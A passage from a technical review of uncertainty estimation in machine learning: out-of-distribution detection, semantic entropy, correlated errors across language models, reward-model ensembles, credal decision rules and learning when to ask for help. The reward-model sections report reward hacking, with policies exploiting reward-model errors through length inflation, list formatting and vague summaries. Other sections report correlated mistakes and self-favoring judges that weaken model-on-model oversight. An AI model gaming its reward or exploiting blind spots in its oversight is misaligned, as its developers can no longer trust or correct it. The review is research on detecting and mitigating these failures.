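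Those scores came from single networks, but Li and colleagues argue that low disagreement between models doesn't show that an input is familiar either. In their thought experiment, a classifier trains on more and more cats and dogs. Its posterior narrows to a single model, and its epistemic uncertainty goes to zero everywhere, including for airplanes, which it has never seen. They also trained a last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for its uncertainty. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, and approached that of a single network.

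The thought experiment assumes that enough data would determine the model everywhere. This is false in Young's hidden-bit problem and for the weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels, but more plausible when only the last layer is uncertain, as in their experiment. The main point doesn't depend on this assumption, because knowing exactly which label the best cat-or-dog classifier would give an airplane doesn't justify calling the airplane a cat or a dog.

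Whether agreement on unfamiliar inputs is a failure depends on what the user wants. If a hospital installs a new scanner, the images come from a different distribution, but doctors would rather have a model that still reads them correctly than one that rejects them all. Agreement on such images is a success if the shared answer is right. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether the goal is to handle a change in the inputs or to detect it.

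### Distance and density in feature space

Methods based on distance make the comparison that ensembles leave out. Tangsali and colleagues point out that an ensemble's disagreement contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs. A feature-distance method passes the input through a trained network, takes the list of features $e(x)$ just before the last layer, and measures how far it lies from the features of the training data. The best-known version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training features:

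$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c).$$

Suppose the features within a class have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A point 2 units from the class average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second, because familiar inputs vary less in the second direction.

The Mahalanobis distance requires only one network and can flag an input that the classifier labels confidently, but it fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs familiar features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because training had not required the network to distinguish them, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Tangsali and colleagues give the same warning about their Gaussian process, which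 compares an input's features with learned reference points. On new car shapes, its uncertainty concentrated around the altered rear of the car, most strongly on estates, but it cannot flag a new shape that the network maps onto features it already uses.

Only some feature directions help detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks and kept only the directions that worked best for a given collection of unfamiliar pictures, which raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But those directions did worse on other collections, so a designer would have to know the unfamiliar inputs in advance to choose them.

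They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures and treated its error rate as the lowest any feature-based method could reach. That rate was above 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. This somewhat overstates the limit, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, and a method that draws curved ones, such as the Mahalanobis distance, might separate features that it cannot. The experiment is still good evidence that many unfamiliar pictures have features very similar to those of familiar ones.

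Density models instead estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Even a perfect estimate is not always the best way to detect unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar values is the same at −2 and 2, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Ranking values by density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them from lowest to highest gives 0.921, but choosing the better ranking requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie. On ImageNet features, detection also improved steadily as Li and colleagues made their density model fit the training data less well.

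### Training on unfamiliar examples

Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds pictures from outside the network's classes to the training set and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the familiar classes, a serious drawback if the aim is a model that tolerates a new scanner.

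Adding an explicit "none of these" class can also miss unfamiliar inputs that don't resemble the examples used to train that class. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

An ensemble's members can similarly be trained to agree with the labels on labelled data and to differ from one another on unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022 for training sets that several rules fit equally well. In the drug example, the researchers would add records of children without outcomes. One member would learn that the drug always works in children and another that it never does, and their mutual information would be 1 bit, which is correct. With unlabelled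 photographs of dogs, some members would have to answer "truck" instead of all agreeing on "cat".

Training members to disagree on a pool of unlabelled inputs gives them a reason to differ away from the labelled data, which the original argument lacked. But like outlier exposure, this method needs a pool that contains the right kind of unfamiliar input. If the pool also contains familiar inputs, such as ordinary cats, the training rewards some members for misclassifying them. Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which bagging and other older ways of making members more diverse harmed deep ensembles.

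There is little direct evidence that rewarding disagreement improves detection. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes one network with several output layers and a training term that rewards disagreement between them. On UCM, a collection of aerial photographs, with five output layers and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 37.9% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar at the lowest weight on the disagreement term and 36.9% at the highest. Results for a single setting varied by about 4 to 5 percentage points between training runs. The comparison had no version with a weight of zero, and it scored images by their highest class probability, not by disagreement, so it can't establish whether members trained to differ are better at marking unfamiliar inputs.

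## Disagreement among language models and reward models

Measuring disagreement among separately trained networks requires several of them, and few organisations can afford to train even one large language model. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers can introduce variation at each of these stages.

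| What varies | What a spread in the answers can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one model | How widely that model spreads its probability over answers | How other plausible models would answer |
| Details added to the question | How much the answer depends on what the user left unsaid | Errors that no rewording changes |
| Fine-tuned copies of one base model | How far the fine-tuning data leave the answer open | Whatever pretraining has already settled |
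| Separate pretraining runs | The effect of the random start and the sample of text | The shared architecture and sources of text |
| Models from different developers | The effect of different data, designs and training | Mistakes that most developers' models share |

Fine-tuned copies, separate pretraining runs and different developers' models have different weights, so their disagreement can reveal epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense of uncertainty about the model. Sampling repeatedly from one model or altering the question does not change the weights.

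### Semantic entropy

Entropy is hard to apply to free text because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by computing entropy over meanings. They want to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked one model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method has three steps:

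1. Sample ten answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$, rescale them to sum to one, and compute

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x).$$

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each cluster works about as well. Suppose all ten answers are worded differently, but seven mean G12C and three mean G12D. The entropy over wordings is 3.32 bits and the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten meant G12C, the semantic entropy would be zero.

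Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The clustering sometimes fails. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and overestimated the model's uncertainty.

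The ten answers all come from one setting of the weights, so they are not an ensemble, and the standard decomposition counts all of their semantic entropy as aleatoric. A model asked to simulate a fair coin should answer heads half the time, so its semantic entropy is 1 bit even if it has nothing left to learn. A model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and that the method does not address consistent errors.

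Semantic entropy still detects many gaps in a model's knowledge, probably because nearly all the questions have one correct answer. A perfect model would have a semantic entropy near zero on them, and any spread comes from the model's shortcomings. Log loss also encourages a model to spread probability over the candidates it can't tell apart, much as Young's predictor for the untested drug learned to output one half. So semantic entropy is a reasonable sign of ignorance on factual questions, but a poor one on questions with several good answers.

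Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, try to estimate uncertainty about the weights from a single model, since they know of no practical way to compute the mutual information at this scale. If every weight had an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a predicted probability $p$ would be approximately

$$\text{Var}(p) \approx \sigma^2 \, \lVert \nabla_w\, p \rVert^2,$$

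so they use the squared length of the gradient as the epistemic score. This measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the weights. It assumes that all weights are equally uncertain, so a weight that the training data pin down counts as much as one they leave free. Grünefeld and colleagues tracked this score and two aleatoric ones while models worked through problems. Together, the scores predicted wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of up to 0.807. On their own, the epistemic scores did slightly worse than the aleatoric ones.

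### Varying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, first tried to build an ensemble by putting different worked examples in the prompt of ChatGPT. The aleatoric estimate should have been much higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, but the two were nearly the same. They then varied the question itself:

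1. Generate several clarifications $C$ of the question $X$. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the United States.
2. Add each clarification to the question and record the model's distribution over answers $Y$.
3. Average these distributions and split the entropy of the average:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\, H(Y \mid X, C)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

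For example, suppose a question could refer to either of two equally likely countries, and for each one the model gives 0.9 to one name and 0.1 to another, with no names in common. The total uncertainty is 1.47 bits. The ambiguity accounts for 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain after clarification.

The formula has the same form as the standard decomposition with the roles reversed. Disagreement between clarified versions measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues concede that treating the remainder as epistemic departs from the traditional definition and requires ambiguity to be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption fails for a clear question about the next toss of a fair coin, where the formula counts one bit of aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

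Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat clarification as one example of their wider definition of epistemic uncertainty, which covers whatever an available experiment could reduce. They argue against limiting it to the weights as follows:

1. People usually use a language model with fixed weights, but they can give it clarifications, retrieved documents, better instructions or worked examples.
2. Each of these can reduce the uncertainty about its answer.
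3. A definition that considers only the weights ignores these reductions, which leaves rejecting the answer as the main response to uncertainty.

On this view, $I(Y; C \mid X)$ measures epistemic uncertainty for any kind of added context $C$, and a system can choose the clarifying question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about $Y$.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that someone has to think of the possible sources of uncertainty in advance. Critics add that no probability distribution covers possibilities that nobody has imagined. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reply that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so an unimagined outcome is a rare event. This reply is weak because giving a sentence a tiny probability doesn't help anyone find the experiment that would show it to be true.

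They also wrongly state that if several sources are independent given the question, the reductions in uncertainty from each add up to the joint reduction. Suppose the answer depends on whether two independent yes-or-no details match. Learning either detail alone does not reduce the uncertainty, but learning both removes the whole bit. Testing one source at a time can therefore miss uncertainty that is entirely reducible.

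The wider definition better describes what a user can do about an uncertain answer. It does not solve the problem of confident errors, because the estimates still come from one model. If the model gives the same wrong answer under every clarification, both terms of the formula are zero.

### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers vary the most, and many systems already use one company's model to check another's. The check works only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

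| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, then, comparing two models' answers would reveal a mistake on only about 40% of the questions that both get wrong. Every pair on HuggingFace agreed more often than they would by guessing, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate on HuggingFace by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Even after allowing for both effects, more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

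Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on mistakes, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of mistaken answers and the others 20% each, two independent models will agree on 44% of their joint mistakes, compared with 33% under random guessing. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from the questions. Whatever the cause, anyone who uses agreement as a sign of reliability will miss these shared mistakes.

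Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which takes account of the models' probabilities as well as their chosen answers. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest evenly. Then

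$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models each assign an average probability of 0.8 to the correct one of four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 = 0.653$. If the observed agreement is 0.72, CAPA is 0.19. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree only as much as their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their question sets. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Goel and colleagues suggest that a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

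CAPA can be positive even when two models don't favor the same wrong answers. Suppose both are certain of the correct answer to the same half of the questions and give all four options equal probability on the other half. Their CAPA is 0.33 only because they find the same questions hard. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and conclude that difficulty does not explain the trend. Kim and colleagues' measure is based only on joint mistakes and also rises with accuracy, which supports that conclusion. Both studies used models from before mid-2025 and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how similar current models' mistakes are in long answers or code.

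Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

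### Several reward models

Reward models are the main case where developers have used disagreement between fine-tuned copies during training. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score answers. Its training data are pairs of answers with a person's choice between them, and its scores $r$ predict that choice:

$$P(\text{second answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_2 - r_1)}}.$$

Developers then train the assistant model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. The policy also learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. At first the answers improve, but after some point they get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

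An ensemble is meant to prevent this by withholding reward where its members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance,

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\, \text{Var}(R_i).$$

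In the table, five reward models score three answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bad, one member fooled | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, all members fooled | 4 from all five | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other two rules reject the bad answer that only one member overrates, but not the one that every member overrates.

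Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on its choices, in one setting reversing a quarter of those choices to imitate disagreement among people. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from the policy, the ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 75% with the reversed labels and about 30% without them. The researchers found no overoptimisation when they took the minimum score or penalised variance, even with 12,500 answers per question.

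Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when a small KL penalty was added to keep the policy close to its starting point. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

### Members that share a pretraining run

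Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out preferences, but when two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 new answers to a question, they disagreed on the best one more than half of the time.

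The researchers then built ensembles of five. They measured how often a larger reward model preferred the answer chosen with each ensemble to one from the original policy. For summaries of online posts, with the largest ensemble members and best-of-$n$ sampling, the results were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

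Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the answers that the others scored highest. This is probably because pretraining determines most of the features a reward model uses, while fine-tuning mainly determines how to turn them into a score. If a feature such as length correlates with better answers in the preference data, reward models with the same features will tend to extend that pattern to new answers in the same way. Similarly, image networks that share their early training end up in the same loss basin.

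Drawing ensemble members from different pretraining runs did not remove the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. After reinforcement learning on preferences for helpful answers, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. On that task, it made little difference whether the members shared a pretraining run.

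The preference data slightly favored longer summaries. Every reward model in the ensemble extended this preference to lengths far beyond those in the data, where there were no examples to correct it. Their scores therefore rose together, and the variance penalty stayed small. Training also pushes the policy toward such answers, so agreement on a wrong score is more dangerous here than in a classifier that receives inputs by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far an answer lies from the preference data.

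These results probably understate the amount of reward hacking, because the larger reward model that served as judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A separate language model detected more reward hacking when used as judge.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers, and in a simulation like that of Coste and colleagues, this model did about as well as three full reward models. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), another group found that members with their own small sets of trainable weights, added to a shared model, resist reward hacking better than members that differ only in the output layer. Others average the weights of several reward models into one, which may make the scores more reliable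 but leaves no disagreement to measure. Members that differ only in their output layers or small sets of added weights have even more in common than the fine-tuned copies that Eisenstein and colleagues found too similar.

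## Abstaining and acting cautiously when the model is unsure

Withholding reward where reward models disagree is a form of caution during training. Once a model is in use, the simplest cautious choice is to abstain, for example by passing a case to a doctor. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. If a wrong answer costs $C$, abstaining costs $A$ and a correct answer costs nothing, then acting on an answer with error probability $e$ costs $eC$ on average. The system should therefore abstain when

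$$e > \frac{A}{C}.$$

If an error costs 10 and abstaining costs 1, the threshold is 0.1.

In practice the system has only estimates of $e$. Suppose five networks predict the same diagnosis but estimate the chance that it is wrong at 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30. A system that uses the average, 0.08, will act, because acting then has an expected loss of 0.8. A system that uses the highest estimate will abstain, because acting then has an expected loss of 3. If all five networks give 0.02 when the true chance of error is one half, both systems will act, with an expected loss of 5. Networks with the same training data and architecture can easily share a mistake like this.

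As with the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias, the spread between the networks makes no difference to a Bayesian who has to decide at once, but it matters if a test can first show which network is right. The system would then act if any of the first four were right, with an average loss of 0.25, and abstain if the fifth were, with a loss of 1. The expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the test is worth up to 0.4. If all five networks had given 0.08, the test would be worth nothing.

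### Decision rules for a credal set

The credal set for the error probability in this example runs from 0.02 to 0.30. Adding a third option, treating the patient but monitoring them closely, shows how the main decision rules differ. Monitoring incurs an immediate loss of 0.8 and a further loss of 4 if the diagnosis is wrong.

| Option | Expected cost if $e$ = 0.02 | If $e$ = 0.08 | If $e$ = 0.30 |
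|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Act and monitor | 0.88 | 1.12 | 2.00 |
| Abstain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gamma-maximin selects the option with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set for that option. The highest expected losses of the three options are 3, 2 and 1, so the rule selects abstaining, which has the loss of 1.

Walley's maximality criterion rules out an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. It rules out nothing here, because monitoring is better than abstaining at 0.02 and better than acting at 0.30.

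Levi's E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Acting is best when $e$ is below 0.1, and abstaining is best when $e$ is above 0.1. Monitoring is never best, because acting is better than monitoring whenever $e$ is below 0.13 and abstaining is better than monitoring whenever $e$ is above 0.05. E-admissibility therefore keeps only acting and abstaining.

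Maximality and E-admissibility often leave several options that someone must still choose among. Gamma-maximin nearly always gives one answer, but a single member of the credal set can determine it. If nineteen networks put the error probability at 0.01 and a twentieth puts it at 0.11, Gamma-maximin abstains, although the average is 0.015. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on why the set is wide.

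### Sets that compare an input with the training data

Most credal predictors take their sets from differences between trained networks, which can agree on an unfamiliar input. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, from October 2026, instead bases the set on how many similar training examples exist. Its method, CreWare, needs one trained network:

1. Run the training examples through the network and store the features that it computes just before its last layer, rescaled so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation don't dominate the distances.
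2. For a new input, find the 200 nearest stored examples. Give each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance.
3. Add up the weights of the examples in each class $k$ to get its evidence $e_k$, and add these to get the total evidence $e$.
4. Estimate the probability of each class as $\hat{p}_k = e_k / e$.
5. Keep every distribution whose relative likelihood, given this evidence, is at least $\alpha$, and return the resulting interval for each class.

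The distributions that pass are those with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e},$$

so the set grows as the evidence shrinks. For example, take two classes, $\alpha = 0.95$ and an estimate of 0.7 for class 1. With total evidence of 20, the interval for class 1 runs from 0.67 to 0.73. With total evidence of 0.2, it runs from 0.35 to 0.94. Posterior networks rely on a similar count.

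In one experiment, networks were trained on pictures of blood cells, and the test pictures were then corrupted at five levels of severity. CreWare's credal sets widened substantially as accuracy fell, while those of six other methods barely changed. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

The difference was also large on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting them with the entropy difference, and the last column gives the best result among the six other methods.

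| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | CreWare | Best other credal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Blood cells | Tissue slides | 0.906 | 0.780 |
| Blood cells | Retinal scans (OCT) | 0.998 | 0.445 |
| Blood cells | Breast ultrasound | 0.983 | 0.095 |

An AUROC of 0.095 means the other methods nearly always gave narrower sets to ultrasound pictures than to blood cells. A system that abstained on wide sets would have rejected the blood cells and labelled the ultrasound pictures.

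CreWare also requires little computation. Training took about a tenth as long as it did for ensembles of ten networks, and compressing 45,000 stored examples into 1,000 representative points left the AUROC on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged.

The method's main weakness is its dependence on the learned features. If the network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar class, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, many stored examples will be nearby and the set will be narrow. The CreWare paper acknowledges Li and colleagues' criticism of detection tests and does not claim to have answered it. It also says that the sensitivity to features needs closer study and that the sets lack the kind of formal guarantee that conformal prediction offers.

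### Guarding against the worst outcomes

Gamma-maximin protects against errors in the probabilities, but it still averages over outcomes, so it may select an action with a known 1% chance of disaster if the other 99% of cases go well enough. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging only the worst share $\tau$ of the losses. CreDRO minimises the same quantity in training, with $\delta$ as the share.

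*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* combines the two kinds of caution. Its rule counts only the part of a loss above a threshold $v$, and chooses the prediction $p$ that makes the worst expected excess over the credal set $\mathcal{K}$ as small as possible:

$$\tilde{p} = \arg\min_p \max_{q \in \mathcal{K}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\max(\ell(p, y) - v,\, 0)\big].$$

The threshold comes from held-out data. The procedure tries many values of $v$ and keeps the one that gives the lowest CVaR.

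Suppose the credal set contains only the distribution (0.8, 0.2), and $v$ is 0.5 in natural logarithms. The rule outputs (0.61, 0.39), which is less confident than the best estimate. A probability of 0.61 for class 1 brings its log loss down to 0.5, so a higher probability would not help if class 1 occurred and would increase the loss if class 2 occurred. With $\tau = 1$ the rule reduces to Gamma-maximin on the ordinary expected loss, and with $\alpha = 1$ the credal set shrinks to the single estimate.

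On pictures of tissue samples, CreWare with this rule matched or beat every competitor's CVaR at each severity of corruption. Its average loss was slightly worse on mildly corrupted pictures and better on badly corrupted ones. Part of the advantage comes from the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. A predictor that gives every class the same probability also does well on the CVaR of the log loss, though its average loss is poor. Under the Brier score, which has a maximum, the advantage grew much less as the corruption got worse.

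In a simulated triage task, a patient is healthy or has flu or sepsis, and the system can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home costs 20, while admitting a healthy one costs 8. The training data included only about 6 of 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation. A single network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and an average cost of 1.63. CreWare with the rule had a CVaR of 6.7 and a slightly higher average cost of 1.97. Applying the same rule to the single network's predictions, or to the credal wrapper's sets, sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the average cost. A cautious rule is therefore useful only if the sets are narrow where the evidence is good.

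With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data instead of 6, the advantage disappeared, and the credal wrapper did slightly better (6.36 against 6.49). The task also suits a distance-based method because its designers placed the unusual patients far from most others. CreWare measured distances directly between the patients' recorded features, so the experiment does not test its dependence on features learned by a network.

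The driving task separates the two kinds of caution more clearly. On a grid, a car can reach its goal by a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or by a long detour. The short route ends in a crash 27% of the time but has the higher average reward, 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The planner chooses using only a fixed record of 1,000 visits to each ordinary cell and $k$ visits to each hazardous one.

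If the record contains no crashes, the observed crash rate is zero however small $k$ is. The credal set, with $\alpha = 0.15$, instead allows any crash probability up to $1 - 0.15^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The researchers compared three planners:

- A planner that maximised average reward at the observed crash rates kept driving through the hazard.
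- A planner that minimised the CVaR at the observed rates also drove through it until the record contained enough crashes.
- A planner that minimised the CVaR over the credal sets never crashed, at any value of $k$.

On a larger map, the planner without credal sets took the short route with up to 67 visits per hazardous cell and became safe only at 167 visits.

The credal planner rates the detour as safe because its cells have so many recorded visits that their worst-case crash probabilities add up to about 5%. With 50 visits per cell, the total would be about 61%, and the planner's calculation would not favor the detour. The task also involves no learned features. The planner is given its exact cell and the number of recorded visits to it, whereas a real car would have to estimate whether a new stretch of road resembles any in its data.

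### Planning from recorded experience

Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying anything out. A common approach is to train a network on the record to predict what each action leads to, then train the agent inside this simulation. The agent tends to find actions that look good only because the simulation is wrong about them, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

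Two methods from 2020 discourage this. In MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a),$$

where $u$ is meant to bound the simulation's error. If it does, an agent's penalised reward in the simulation is no more than what it would really earn. In MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, the simulated run stops with a large penalty wherever two members of an ensemble predict outcomes that are too far apart. If five networks predict that an action will move a robot's arm to 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.6, the largest gap is 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 ends the run.

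In practice, MOPO penalizes an action by the largest noise level that any member of an ensemble predicts for its outcome, a penalty that MOPO's theory doesn't cover. An action with thoroughly recorded but random results can therefore get as large a penalty as an unfamiliar one. In 2021, Cong Lu and colleagues compared several such penalties. They noted that the theory calls for the distance between the simulated and true dynamics, while implementations use an uncertainty estimate. The best settings they found were very different from those that researchers had chosen by hand. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty in COMBO, a 2021 successor to MOPO, arguing that uncertainty estimates for deep networks can be unreliable. COMBO instead lowers the estimated value of simulated situations that the recorded data don't support.

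### Asking for help

An agent that can consult a person can ask for help when it is unsure instead of always avoiding the situation. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policies to imitate an expert and uses their disagreement to decide when to consult the expert. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the agent keeps control only if the standard deviation of the policies' actions is below one threshold and their average action is within another threshold of the expert's.

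*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows in a driving simulator that an agent relying on ensemble disagreement can miss dangerous situations and ask for help unnecessarily. When a car in front turned suddenly, the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold and the agent did not ask for help before a safety violation. It did ask on a curve that it could already handle. Policies can also agree in a common situation even if they have all learned the wrong action. Cai and colleagues instead train a network to predict when the agent's action will differ from the expert's, and report a 40% improvement in expert effort and learning efficiency over an uncertainty-based method.

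Tests on physical robots point the same way. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports the share of steps in which a person had to intervene:

| Method | Placing a cup | Inserting a block |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement above a threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| A person intervenes when they see fit | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The paper's own method | 0.06 | 0.05 |

These comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method. Also, fewer interventions are an improvement only if the robot does the task equally well.

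Two broader studies tested simpler signals than an ensemble. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In testing the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often ran past it. The researchers let the agent hand single steps to an expert whenever its confidence in its next action was low, and compared five measures of confidence over 1,000 levels.

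All five did better than never asking for help, but worse than asking at random equally often. The agent mostly asked too late, after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. A detector of unusual features inside the agent's network did about as well as asking at random. To find out what was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained helpers directly on the test levels. One given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. One given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges.

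This suggests that the agent's network had not learned to represent the coin at all. An ensemble would probably not have helped, because all its members would have trained on the same levels, where they could earn full reward by running right.

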